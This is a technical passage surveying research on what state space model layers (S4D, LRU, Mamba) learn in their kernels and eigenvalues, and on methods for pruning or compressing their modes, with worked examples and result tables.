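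The clearest match comes from images. A network that reads a 32 × 32 image row by row receives a sequence of 1,024 pixels, so the pixel directly above the current one arrived 32 steps earlier. Solozabal and colleagues trained S4D on colour images in this form and found that its kernels had clear peaks at multiples of 32 steps. On Path-X, whose images are 128 pixels wide, the kernels had peaks 128 steps apart.

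The data contain the same periods as the learned modes. In Fourier transforms of 10,000 sequences per dataset, the images had a strong component with a period of 32 steps, and Path-X had one at 128 steps, along with its harmonics. ListOps, which has no rows, had no such component.

These findings concern whole kernels. One mode with a period of 32 steps produces a broad wave that stays above half its height for five steps on either side of each peak. A narrow peak needs several modes, with periods of 32, 16, 10.7, 8 steps and so on, that come into phase every 32 steps. When Δ = 1/16, mode n of S4D-Lin has a period of 32/n steps, which gives exactly these periods. With equal weights and the usual starting decay, the peak at 32 steps is 37% as high as the one at zero, and the peak at 64 steps is 14% as high.

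A suitable set of modes can exist before training. Solozabal and colleagues drew Δ from the usual range of 0.001 to 0.1, which includes 1/16, so training may only have had to find the weights.

They explain S4D-Lin's earlier failure on Path-X in a similar way. Its initial Δ was at most 0.01, but the slowest-rotating mode has a period of 128 steps only if Δ is 2/128, or about 0.016. The network learned the task once they raised the upper limit on the initial Δ to 0.1. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because at Δ = 0.0078, within the old range, the even-numbered modes already have periods of 128, 64, 42.7 steps and so on. The wider range also gave the layer many more modes with short memories, which may have helped.

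The peaks don't seem necessary for the network's accuracy. When Solozabal and colleagues retrained it on images using shorter and shorter kernels, it kept its original accuracy with only 32 coefficients per kernel. The first coefficient applies to the current pixel, so each kernel reaches back 31 steps, one short of the pixel above. Four layers together can still reach back 124 steps, so the network can combine rows in stages without any single kernel peaking at 32 steps.

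Most of the network's recurrent systems also did very little. The network had 512 small systems, one for each channel in its four layers of 128, and Solozabal and colleagues measured how strongly each could amplify a steady wave. Only first-layer systems with Δ in a narrow range had a noticeable gain. A system with low gain can still be useful, because later layers can amplify its output. But when the researchers retrained the network with recurrence in the first layer only, it lost little accuracy.

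### Spreading the modes evenly with S4D-DFouT

If a layer works well only when its starting periods happen to suit the data, one remedy is to cover all periods evenly. S4D-DFouT, Solozabal and colleagues' discrete-time initialization, does this with the eigenvalues

λ_n = exp(−ξ_n/2 + 2πi n/N), for n = 0, 1, ..., N − 1

The angles divide the circle into N equal parts, and the trainable number ξ_n sets the decay. Changing the decay does not change the angles, whereas changing Δ in S4D-Lin does. Without an offset, all H channels in a layer would use the same N angles, so channel h (counting from 1) rotates its angles by 2π(h − 1)/(NH). This spaces the layer's NH angles evenly around the circle. For real inputs, half the circle is enough.

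In the delay task, where S4D-Lin could reproduce a signal 1,000 steps later with Δ = 0.002 but not with 0.003, S4D-DFouT succeeded at every setting they tried. Results on other tasks are mixed. These are accuracies in percent:

| | S4D-Lin | S4D-Inv | S4D-DFouT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 90.42 | 90.69 | 89.87 |
| Colour images, pixels permuted | 64.51 | 64.88 | 65.72 |
| Speech at 16,000 samples per second | 96.25 | 96.18 | 96.07 |
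| The same networks tested at 8,000 | 91.58 | 91.80 | 93.85 |
| Path-X | 96.02 | 92.80 | 94.17 |

S4D-DFouT also reached 87.89% on PathX-256, a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels. No earlier model had learned this task from scratch, although S4 had reached 87.11% after pretraining on the task's own images. On medical sensor signals, S4D-DFouT had larger errors than S4D-Lin for heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen.

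Having the right period among the starting values isn't enough. One variant started with periods of exactly 1, 2, 3, ..., N steps, including the row length of 32, but scored only 84.29% on colour images. This fits the explanation above, because the variant has periods of 32, 16 and 8 but not 10.7 or 6.4, and so lacks many of the modes that make a narrow peak.

Solozabal and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which removes the pattern that repeats every 32 steps without removing any information. Accuracy fell by about 25 points with all three initializations, so the networks depend on the order of the pixels. The paper doesn't show the kernels that S4D learned on shuffled images, which should lack the peaks at 32 if those peaks reflect the data.

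The same paper has some evidence on individual eigenvalues, which suggests that they reflect a network's initialization more clearly than what it learned about images. After training on colour images, the eigenvalues of S4D-Lin formed spirals, those of S4D-Inv spread more evenly around the circle, and those of S4D-DFouT kept their original half-circle. Despite these differences, the three networks' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

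### Kernels trained on source code

Program code has no fixed row length, so it's less obvious which rhythms a kernel should match. Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, trained networks with a single S4D layer to detect security vulnerabilities in functions from Chromium and the Debian Linux kernel. They cut each function to at most 256 tokens, and the networks differed in what came before and after the S4D layer. For each design they found the strongest frequency in the trained kernel:

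| Design | Strongest period, in tokens | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| S4D alone | 5–6 | 87.02 |
| Channel-by-channel convolution, then S4D | 12 | 87.17 |
| Ordinary convolution, then S4D | 7 | 86.22 |
| State memory replay, then S4D | 50 | 88.03 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. State memory replay multiplies the convolution's output by the original token vectors before passing it to S4D. Ravikumar and colleagues describe its kernel as low-pass, meaning it mainly lets slow variations through. They conclude that this design was the best because it learned long-range dependencies.

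The performance differences are too small to support strong conclusions. A convolution with no S4D layer scored 87.66, better than three of the four designs. The test set has about 2,270 functions, so one point of accuracy is about 23 functions, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. About 90% of the functions in the dataset are safe, so labeling every function safe would be right more often than any of the networks, although their training gave extra weight to the rare vulnerable functions.

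The study shows that the surrounding layers can change which kernel S4D learns from the same data. It doesn't test whether the code has patterns that repeat every 5 or 50 tokens.

In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined a deeper network, CodeSSM. Each of its 12 layers has one S4D kernel that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, and all channels in a layer share these two kernels. Wu and colleagues point out that a kernel's strongest frequency can be misleading if most of the kernel's energy is at other frequencies. They instead classified kernels by their average frequency, weighted by strength, and by their ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency energy. By the first measure, a kernel is low-pass if the average is below 0.16 cycles per token, high-pass if it is above 0.33, and band-pass in between.

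The pretrained network had all three types. In layer 8, for example, the forward kernel was high-pass and the backward kernel low-pass, while layer 10 had the reverse. These two layers also held the most information about the code's structure, such as which variables depend on each other.

Wu and colleagues then trained the network further on type inference, which means working out the types of variables. The forward kernels of layers 1 and 4 shifted to higher frequencies, becoming high-pass and band-pass. Because both versions of the network come from the same pretraining, this is good evidence that the task can change whole kernels. But the paper shows only one set of kernels for each version, and Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at these kernels.

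They interpret the shift as a move towards short-range dependencies and link it to CodeSSM's poor results on type inference. Yet the network lost information about nearby tokens in particular. Wu and colleagues suggest that two kernels per layer are too few to learn both short-range and long-range dependencies. Adding a small convolution for high frequencies raised the F1 score for type inference from 59.24 to 60.04, and using eight kernels per direction raised it to 61.22. The network with the added convolution had even more high-pass kernels in its early layers than the original, so high-pass kernels can't be harmful in themselves.

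Both studies equate low frequencies with long memory, which isn't generally correct, because how far back a kernel reaches depends on how quickly it decays. The mode λ = 0.9 is low-pass but has a half-life of 6.6 steps, while λ = −0.999 is high-pass and has a half-life of 693 steps.

### Eigenvalue sizes across tasks and architectures

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, studied decay directly by comparing the sizes of eigenvalues before and after training in six kinds of layer: S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three forms of attention. An attention layer can also be written as a linear recurrence, with a single eigenvalue that changes at every token and multiplies the whole state. An early input's influence on a later output then depends on the product of the eigenvalues in between, as in Mamba.

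The five tasks were ListOps, film reviews, images, predicting text from Wikipedia, and a recall test in which the network must find the values for given keys. On the first three, which need long memory, the networks that performed well had many eigenvalues close to 1. On the recall test and Wikipedia text, successful networks also had eigenvalues near 0, which let them discard irrelevant information.

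This evidence concerns the whole set of eigenvalues, mostly their sizes, and is stronger for selective layers and attention than for layers with fixed modes. S4's eigenvalues clustered near 1 on every task, so their distribution is a poor guide to which task the layer had learned. S4 and the LRU rarely had eigenvalues near 0, even on the recall test, where they did worse than attention.

Changing the architecture gave more direct evidence. When Rickenbach and colleagues added a separate gate to attention layers that could discard information by itself, the eigenvalues moved away from 0 on film reviews and the recall test. Adding a short convolution, which supplies the most recent tokens, made eigenvalues near 0 more common. The convolution also let Mamba-2 and ordinary attention solve the recall test with one layer instead of two. These results suggest that eigenvalue sizes depend on what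 the rest of the model leaves the recurrence to do.

They also used the eigenvalues of one attention model to choose which pixels to grey out in 890 images. Greying out pixels with eigenvalues close to 1 caused about five times as many errors as greying out the same number of pixels with low eigenvalues. This test isn't possible in S4D or the LRU because they apply the same eigenvalues to every pixel.

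Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that training doesn't preserve the starting eigenvalues. The magnitudes of S4's eigenvalues mostly began between 0.5 and 1 and moved towards 1, while those of the LRU often drifted, most clearly on ListOps and images. These findings cover only magnitudes. The paper also plots the eigenvalues in the complex plane, which shows their frequencies too. There, the LRU's eigenvalues shifted in a similar way in every layer and S4's stayed spread around a circle, but Rickenbach and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from these plots.

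### Why frequencies tend to stay where they start

Other evidence suggests that S4D's frequencies move very little. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, trained S4D on colour images for 100 epochs and measured how far each group of parameters had moved relative to its starting size:

| Parameter | Average relative change |
|---|---|
| Real parts of a_n (decay) | 1,003 |
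| Imaginary parts of a_n (frequency) | 0.014 |
| Products of input and readout weights | 1.18 |
| Direct term D | 0.89 |

On average, the frequencies moved by 1.4%, while the decay rates changed about a thousandfold. A decay rate that falls to zero changes by only 100%, so an average this large must come from modes that now fade far faster than at the start. This seems to conflict with the finding that S4's eigenvalues gather near 1, but both can be true if a small share of modes has very large decay rates, or if Δ fell during training.

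The table doesn't list Δ, which also scales every period. The measurement therefore shows that the relative spacing of the frequencies hardly changed, but not that the periods, measured in steps, stayed fixed.

Yu and colleagues explain why the frequencies move so little. A small change in ω_n shifts the peak of the mode's response along the frequency axis, which changes the layer's response a lot near the peak and very little elsewhere. They prove that the effect of an error at a distant frequency s on the gradient of ω_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/s². A mode can therefore get stuck at a nearby frequency that is slightly useful, even when a much more useful one lies further away.

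They show this with a single mode whose decay is fixed and whose frequency and weight are learned. The target response has a large peak at frequency −50 with weight 5, a small one at +50 with weight 0.2, and a faint ripple between −2π and 2π. A mode that starts above about 24.5 moves right and reaches the small peak. One that starts a little below 24.5 moves left towards the large peak but gets stuck in the ripple, although the ripple is only 0.2% as high as that peak. The mode's final frequency therefore depends on where it started as well as on the target.

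The usual starting values also favour low frequencies, a tendency Yu and colleagues call frequency bias. S4D-Lin's frequencies go up to a limit proportional to N, and well above this limit the layer responds to all frequencies almost identically, whatever its weights. When Yu and colleagues trained S4D to estimate the strengths of three waves with frequencies of 1, 16 and 256, it did much better at low frequencies than at high ones.

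Multiplying all the starting frequencies by a constant can change the bias. Another method multiplies the layer's response at each frequency s by (1 + |s|)^β, so that a positive β makes training more sensitive to high frequencies. In an image-denoising task, these methods could strengthen, weaken or reverse the bias. With both methods, S4D averaged 88.26% on the Long Range Arena.

### Networks with frozen eigenvalues

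If a layer's eigenvalues had to fit the data, freezing them at their starting values should lower accuracy. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, tested this with S4D on the whole Long Range Arena. They used five sets of starting eigenvalues and trained each network six times with different random seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in percent for S4D-Lin and for the eigenvalues of a random matrix:

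| Task | S4D-Lin, trained | S4D-Lin, frozen | Random, trained | Random, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.7–59.8 | 57.7–59.3 | 47.6–55.2 | 47.7–53.5 |
| Text | 83.0–84.8 | 84.3–85.0 | 83.5–85.7 | 81.3–84.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.0–84.3 | 89.8–90.3 | 89.9–90.3 | 89.6–90.1 |
| Images | 86.0–86.8 | 87.1–87.7 | 81.5–82.0 | 69.8–73.3 |
| Pathfinder | 86.5–89.6 | 87.2–89.2 | 84.6–87.0 | 77.7–82.4 |
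| Path-X | 91.2–92.6 | 92.2–93.3 | 84.1–87.7 | 77.3–82.0 |

Freezing S4D-Lin's eigenvalues did little harm on any task and helped slightly on images and Path-X. It also gave a large gain on Retrieval, but probably because the version with trainable eigenvalues trained poorly, since other researchers have reached about 91% there with trainable eigenvalues. Guan and colleagues suggest that frozen eigenvalues reduce overfitting.

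Training randomly initialized eigenvalues raised accuracy on images by around 10 percentage points, so training can move eigenvalues in a useful direction when they start in the wrong place. But accuracy was still about 5 points below that of S4D-Lin with frozen eigenvalues.

Guan and colleagues relate this to memory, which they measure by how well a linear readout can recover the input from a given number of steps ago. Summed over all delays, this measure can't exceed the number of modes, so a layer that remembers inputs for longer recovers them less accurately. If a layer starts with no memory of inputs from 500 steps ago, the gradient of the readout contains no information about how to use them. The gradient therefore can't guide training to extend the memory that far, though training may happen to do so. On Pathfinder, training lengthened the memory of poorly initialized layers, but not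 beyond what S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv had at the start.

The main exception is speech, where freezing A and B lowered S4D-Lin's accuracy by 14 percentage points in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. On blood oxygen, the frozen layer had a smaller error, 0.094 compared with 0.103. Gu and colleagues suspect that Δ started at unsuitable values for speech, so the layer's memory didn't cover the whole recording until training adjusted A and B. In support of this, they point out that freezing lowered accuracy most in two S4 variants designed to remember only a limited window, from 90.4% to 57.4% in one and from 90.8% to 69.6% in the other.

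Speech is therefore a better place than images to look for learned modes. Even in speech, the improvement may come from longer half-lives rather than frequencies that match the sounds.

### When a single eigenvalue moves to its target

Training can produce a single mode that matches the task. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how this happens in a linear network with a full recurrent matrix W. The network runs in continuous time, and without W its state would decay at a rate of 1. It receives white noise and must output a running sum in which past noise decays at a rate c*, so the ideal kernel is exp(−c*t). A single mode can produce this kernel if W has an eigenvalue of 1 − c*.

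Suppose the entries of W start out small. The input and readout weights first line up with each other, and W then grows along the direction they share. One eigenvalue leaves the cluster around zero and moves to 1 − c*, while the others stay behind. For c* = 0.2, it ends at 0.8, which gives a half-life of about 3.5 time units. From the moment the weights line up, two numbers describe the whole network: the mode's decay rate c and the shared size u of the input and readout weights. The kernel is then u² exp(−ct), and integrating its squared difference from the target gives the loss

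u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*).

The loss is zero at c = c* and u = 1. Following its gradient predicted accurately how the eigenvalue moved in a network of 250 units.

A conjugate pair of eigenvalues can move in the same way. When the target kernel was a fading oscillation, exp(−0.1t) cos(t), two eigenvalues moved to 0.9 ± i and the rest hardly changed. However, Bordelon and colleagues started this network with one pair already outside the cluster, which made the result easier to obtain than from a fully random start.

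The outcome changes when the initial weights are large, because the starting eigenvalues fill a disk of radius σ, where σ sets the size of the weights. If the target lies inside the disk, the network can build the kernel by combining many of its existing modes. With σ = 0.98 and a target of 0.7, the eigenvalues didn't visibly move during training. The network learned a kernel that decays at the right rate, but no single mode corresponded to that rate.

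Bordelon and colleagues found that the change occurs at about 1 − c* = σ, the edge of the disk. Similarly, they proved that a very large network in which only the readout is trainable can learn the target only if c* lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ.

S4D and the LRU resemble the network with large initial weights because they start with modes spread over a wide range of decay rates and frequencies. They can therefore often represent a rhythm by adjusting the weights of existing modes, so the rhythm may appear in the kernel without appearing in any single eigenvalue. This is only a likely explanation for the image results, because the theory covers one layer with a full matrix and simple targets. The theory also suggests that a matching mode is most likely to emerge when the layer starts without any modes that suit the task.

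### Comparing training runs

A mode that reflects the data should reappear when the network is trained again from a different random seed. No study described here tests this for single modes. Guan and colleagues used six seeds but compared only accuracy, and Wu and colleagues averaged their scores over three seeds. Rickenbach and colleagues came closest by plotting the eigenvalues for four seeds, and they found similar distributions. But two runs can have similar distributions while their important modes have different frequencies.

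Agreement between runs of S4D-Lin would be weak evidence that its modes match patterns in the data. Every run starts with the same values of ω_n, so if these hardly move during training, they will agree even if the network has learned nothing about frequency from the data. The LRU would be a better test because it draws its initial angles at random. One could train it several times on the same images and check whether the modes with large weights end up at the same frequencies. As a control, one could repeat the training on images 48 pixels wide and on shuffled images. Modes that reflect the rows should have periods of 48, 24 and 16 steps on the wider images and disappear on the shuffled ones.

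## Removing modes to measure what each contributes

To find out whether a network uses a mode, you can delete it by setting its readout strength c_n to zero, then measure what changes. If the layer stores both members of a conjugate pair, you need to delete both, because deleting only one would leave half of the pair's contribution in place.

The damage can be measured in the layer's own output or in the network's score on its task. The first can be calculated exactly.

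### The exact error in a layer's output

Write m_{n,k} = Re(c_n x_{n,k}) for the contribution of mode n to the output at step k. The output is the sum of these contributions plus D u_k. The modes are independent, so deleting a set S of them leaves the other contributions as they were. The output at step k therefore changes by exactly the sum of the deleted contributions. Squaring that change and adding up over all steps gives

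error(S) = Σ_k (Σ_{n in S} m_{n,k})² = Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in S} G_ij, with G_ij = Σ_k m_{i,k} m_{j,k}.

The table of all G_ij is called a Gram matrix. The diagonal entry G_ii is the energy of mode i alone. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two modes mostly reinforce each other and negative if they mostly cancel. The error from removing modes 1 and 2 together is G_11 + G_22 + 2G_12.

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) applies this formula to Mamba. One pass over the data gives the matrix, and the error from removing any set of modes can then be computed by adding entries of the matrix. A channel with 16 modes has 136 different entries, which are enough to compute the error for all 65,536 possible sets. Bhattacharya also deleted modes from running models in 4,464 configurations, and the measured errors typically matched the formula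 to about one part in a million.

### When the weakest mode is the wrong one to delete

The kernel 10 · 0.9^k − 10 · 0.8^k, which came up earlier as an example of nearly parallel eigenvectors, shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. After a single unit input, the two contributions are 10 · 0.9^k and −10 · 0.8^k, and geometric series give

G_11 = 100 / (1 − 0.81) = 526

G_22 = 100 / (1 − 0.64) = 278

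G_12 = −100 / (1 − 0.72) = −357

The energy of the whole output is 526 + 278 − 714 = 90, which is less than that of either mode.

| What remains of the layer | Energy of the error |
|---|---|
| 10 · 0.9^k | 278 |
| −10 · 0.8^k | 526 |
| Nothing | 90 |
| 3.2 · 0.9^k | 35 |

Ranking the modes by energy would lead us to delete the second one, but that causes an error three times as large as the entire output, which is worse than deleting both modes. As the last row shows, giving the remaining first mode the best possible new weight removes most of this error. Retraining a network after a deletion allows this kind of repair, so it measures whether the network needs the mode, whereas testing without retraining measures whether the current network uses it.

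The ranking also depends on the input. With a constant input of 1, the two contributions settle at 100 and −50. With an input that alternates between +1 and −1, their sizes are 5.3 and 5.6, so the second mode contributes more. The Gram matrix should therefore come from the data the network processes.

Well-separated oscillations barely overlap, so the costs of deleting them nearly add up.

### Ranking all the modes in a network

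A deep network has too many sets of modes to test them all, and an error in one layer changes the inputs of the next. Pruning methods therefore score each mode and delete the lowest-scoring ones.

*Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (Gwak, Moon and colleagues, 2024) introduced layer-adaptive state pruning (LAST), which scores each mode by its worst-case gain. This gain is the peak of the mode's frequency response, |w| / (1 − |λ|), where w is the mode weight. With many inputs and outputs, the length of b_n times the length of c_n replaces |w|. LAST squares the gain and divides the result by the sum of the squared gains of that mode and all stronger modes in the same layer. This makes scores comparable across layers, since some layers amplify everything more than others.

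Across ten tasks, LAST removed an average of 33% of the modes in S5 without retraining, and accuracy fell by 0.52 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered accuracy by 29.5 points, and choosing them by squared gain without the division lowered it by 7.5. On Path-X, the full network's accuracy was 98.41%. With 30% of the modes removed, it was 97.95% with the division and 69.21% without it.

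The averages hide large differences between tasks. On film reviews, removing 80% of S4D's modes lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On greyscale images, removing 10% with LAST lowered it by at least a point, even though Solozabal and colleagues found most of the recurrent systems in their image network nearly inactive. The comparison between methods also somewhat favours LAST, at least on the Long Range Arena, because Gwak and colleagues picked the largest share of modes that LAST could remove while losing less than a point of accuracy, then tested the other rankings at that share.

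Their theoretical argument for the score wrongly assumes that the squared error from deleting several modes is at most the sum of the squared errors from deleting each one. If two modes are identical, deleting both produces twice the error of deleting one, so the squared error is four times as large, but the sum of the separate squared errors is only twice as large. A valid bound would add the gains before squaring. In the experiments, the score still works well as a rule of thumb.

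*AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) replaces the worst-case gain with the mode's energy after a unit input, |w|² / (1 − |λ|²). This gives slow modes less of an advantage. With equal weights, a mode with |λ| = 0.99 has 100 times the squared gain of a mode with |λ| = 0.9, but only about 9.5 times the energy. The method removed an average of 60.8% of S5's modes on the Long Range Arena, with a loss of 0.29 points and no retraining.

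AIRE-Prune treats the energies of the modes as roughly additive. In the two-mode example, they add up to 804, but the layer's actual energy is 90. The approximation is probably better in S5, where two modes can cancel only if they read from similar combinations of inputs and write to similar combinations of outputs. Such similarity should be less common with hundreds of channels than in a layer with one input and one output.

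### Mixing the modes before removing any

Balanced truncation is another way to shrink a linear system. It first changes coordinates so that the least important part of the state is easy to cut off. The new coordinates are generally mixtures of modes.

The method needs two matrices. The controllability Gramian P describes how strongly white-noise input drives the state in each direction. The observability Gramian Q describes how much output energy each direction of the state goes on to produce. For a diagonal layer with real modes and one input and output, their entries are

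P_ij = b_i b_j / (1 − λ_i λ_j) and Q_ij = c_i c_j / (1 − λ_i λ_j).

The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ are the Hankel singular values. A change of coordinates alters P and Q but not these values, so they describe the layer's behaviour rather than the choice of coordinates. In balanced coordinates, P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. If a coordinate has a small Hankel singular value, inputs barely affect it, it barely affects outputs, or both.

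Removing the coordinates with the smallest values produces an error whose worst-case gain is at most twice the sum of the discarded values (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025, *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*).

For the kernel 10 · 0.9^k − 10 · 0.8^k, the Hankel singular values are 30.9 and 6.0. Keeping one balanced coordinate gives the kernel

2.43 · 0.959^k.

Its error energy is 17, half that of the best reweighted original mode. The worst-case gain of the error is about 10, within the guaranteed bound of 12.1. Deleting the second mode gives a worst-case error gain of 50.

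But the new mode has a half-life of 16.5 steps, while the two it replaced had half-lives of 6.6 and 3.1 steps. The compressed layer imitates the original well despite this mismatch, so good compression is not evidence that the compressed layer's values describe anything in the original network.

*Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (2024) applied balanced truncation to trained DSS layers. In *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024) diagonalised the truncated system again to fit the format of an LRU layer. They trained a network with 100 modes per layer to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, once normally and once with each of two added penalties. Penalising the sizes of the eigenvalues pushed many of them towards zero. Penalising the Hankel singular values made those values fall off sharply but left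 no eigenvalue near zero.

All three networks predicted about equally well. Forgione and colleagues could remove 91 modes from the network trained with the first penalty and 91 balanced coordinates from the one trained with the second, losing less than one point of fit each time. When removing modes, they replaced each one with its response to a constant input, which they added to D. Depending on the penalty, training on the same task can thus produce a network in which most single modes are dispensable or one in which only mixtures of modes are. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) similarly found in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* that penalising the singular values during training made layers up to ten times more compressible.

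### Shrinking the state during training

Chahine and colleagues apply balanced truncation during an LRU's training. On most tasks, they try to shrink each layer four times in the first tenth of training. Each time, they keep the fewest balanced coordinates whose Hankel singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, then diagonalise the result. This assumes that coordinates that are unimportant early in training stay unimportant. Chahine and colleagues can't prove this, but the order of the singular values changed little in the layers they tracked.

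The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the best three of five runs:

| Task | Modes per layer | Shrunk in training | Small from the start | Full size throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 384 to 93 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| Colour images | 384 to 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 to 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| ListOps | 256 to 82 | 51.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
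| Retrieval | 256 to 84 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| Film reviews | 192 to 95 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| Pathfinder | 256 to 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

On images, a network that starts large and shrinks clearly beats one that is small from the start. Training that shrinks the network to 93 modes is also 1.5 times as fast as training at full size. On the last three tasks, small networks do nearly as well as large ones, so shrinking brings no benefit. The ListOps result is less certain because the networks that started small did better at 110 and 135 modes.

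The image results suggest that a layer can need more modes to learn a task than to perform it. If so, some modes in a trained network may have been useful only during training, and deleting them would do little harm.

### State coordinates in Mamba-2

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) prunes the state of Mamba-2. It runs the model on sample text. For each state coordinate, it multiplies the coordinate's square by the square of its readout and sums the products over the text. These sums are the diagonal of a Gram matrix, so they leave out overlap between coordinates.

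They measured the damage by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 13 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely ones. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters after removing half of the state:

| Coordinates chosen by | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full model | 13.17 |
| State and readout together (GHOST) | 14.23 |
| State alone | 14.56 |
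| Readout alone | 16.16 |
| Chance | 17.77 |
| Size of the learned weights | 29.34 |

Choosing what to remove by weight size was much worse than choosing at random. Across the model's 6,144 groups of state coordinates, Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between weight size and activity. These weights produce B and C from the current token, so they measure contribution less directly than the fixed mode weights of S4D or the LRU.

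In Mamba-2, all state coordinates within a head (a group of channels) share a decay rate, so they aren't modes with their own half-lives, and any invertible mixture of them follows the same recurrence. Shang, Cao and Han (2026) use this property in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*. They use sample text to estimate how the coordinates are jointly written and read, then keep the mixtures that matter most. They also give more of the remaining state to layers whose Hankel singular values fall off slowly. Halving the state this way raised perplexity by an average of 0.3 across five models, compared with 1.6 for GHOST.

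Perplexity did not reflect all the damage from shrinking the state. Shang and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a text of 512 tokens and asked the models to repeat it. With half the state, their method kept 97% of the original models' accuracy and GHOST kept 67%. With a quarter of the state, their method kept 77%, but only 5% when every layer kept the same share of its state. In the smallest model, two ways of dividing the same total state between layers differed by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in accuracy at repeating the number.

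They traced this ability to a few layers by reducing the state of one layer at a time from 128 coordinates to 8. In the smallest model, which has 24 layers and recalled 76% of the numbers, reducing layer 4 lowered recall by 67 percentage points. Reducing layer 14 lowered it by 45 points and layer 10 by 34, while each of the other layers lowered it by at most 5. Deleting parts of the state can therefore reveal a specific role, provided the test measures a specific ability.

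### Modes whose importance depends on the text

The methods so far choose one set of modes and keep it for every input. Bhattacharya examines whether trained Mamba models have such a set. The study covers five original Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models. It uses 1,024-token passages of English prose, program code and technical writing.

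Each channel in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba has 16 modes. Bhattacharya kept eight and compared two ways of choosing them. The fixed choice was the eight with the highest average energy on half of the passages, and it was tested on the other half. The passage-specific choice was the eight with the highest energy in the passage being tested. The passage-specific error divided by the fixed error is 1 if the same modes matter in every passage, and less than 1 if they change between passages.

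In the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed choice roughly doubled the error. In the smaller Mamba models, the effect was concentrated about 60% to 75% of the way through the network, and the last layers used nearly the same modes for every passage. The affected layers also spread their output over about five to eight modes per channel, compared with about two at either end of the network.

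In all 368 layers of the eight models, the selected modes differed more between kinds of text than within one kind. The difference was modest, with a typical ratio between 1.15 and 1.32. An early test gave a ratio of 1.28, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance, so the error ratios are the stronger evidence.

Both choices rank modes by each mode's own energy, so cancellation between modes could make either ranking wrong. Leaving the off-diagonal entries out of the error calculation changed the ratios little, with a correlation of 0.96 across layers. This supports the comparison between the two choices, but the off-diagonal entries may still be large if they raise or lower both errors together.

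In Mamba, the write map B, the readout C and the time step Δ depend on the current token. To find what causes the change, Bhattacharya fixed each one at its average and recalculated the error ratio. The Mamba column is the median over the most affected layers, and the Mamba-2 columns are medians over all layers.

| | Mamba, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
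| B fixed | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C fixed | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ fixed | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fixing B removes most of the effect, while fixing Δ does almost nothing. This makes sense because B can write a token into one mode and not another, whereas all modes in a channel share the same Δ. A larger Δ strengthens every write equally, and it favours some modes over others only by changing how fast they fade.

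Bhattacharya also calls B "largely sufficient" for the effect, but the evidence for that is weaker. With only B free to vary, the ratio was 0.87, less than halfway from 1 to 0.70.

Slow modes varied the most in whether they were among the top eight. Bhattacharya measured this on a scale where a mode scores 0 if it is always or never in the top eight and 1 if it is there half the time. The slowest tenth of modes scored 0.78 and fast modes about 0.3. A slow mode accumulates input over many tokens, so its size depends on much more of the context than a fast mode's does.

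**The effect on predictions.** These are the perplexities after removing half of the state:

| Model | Full | Fixed choice by energy | Hankel-style score | LAST-style score | Choice from the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba 790M | 8.05 | 8.78 | 9.29 | 12.23 | 7.75 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 7.52 | 8.25 | 8.49 | 8.62 | 7.31 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
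| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

The Hankel-style and LAST-style scores are adaptations, since the original formulas assume fixed layers. Removing a fixed set chosen by energy raised perplexity from 12.30 to 13.58 on the 130M Mamba-2 model and from 8.07 to 8.53 on the 780M model. Choosing the set from the same passage lowered perplexity to 11.00 and 7.33. GHOST's own code gave 13.98 and 8.77, slightly worse than the fixed set. On machines with Mamba's fast GPU programs installed, that code at first removed nothing and gave no warning, so deletion experiments should include a check that the deleted values are zero.

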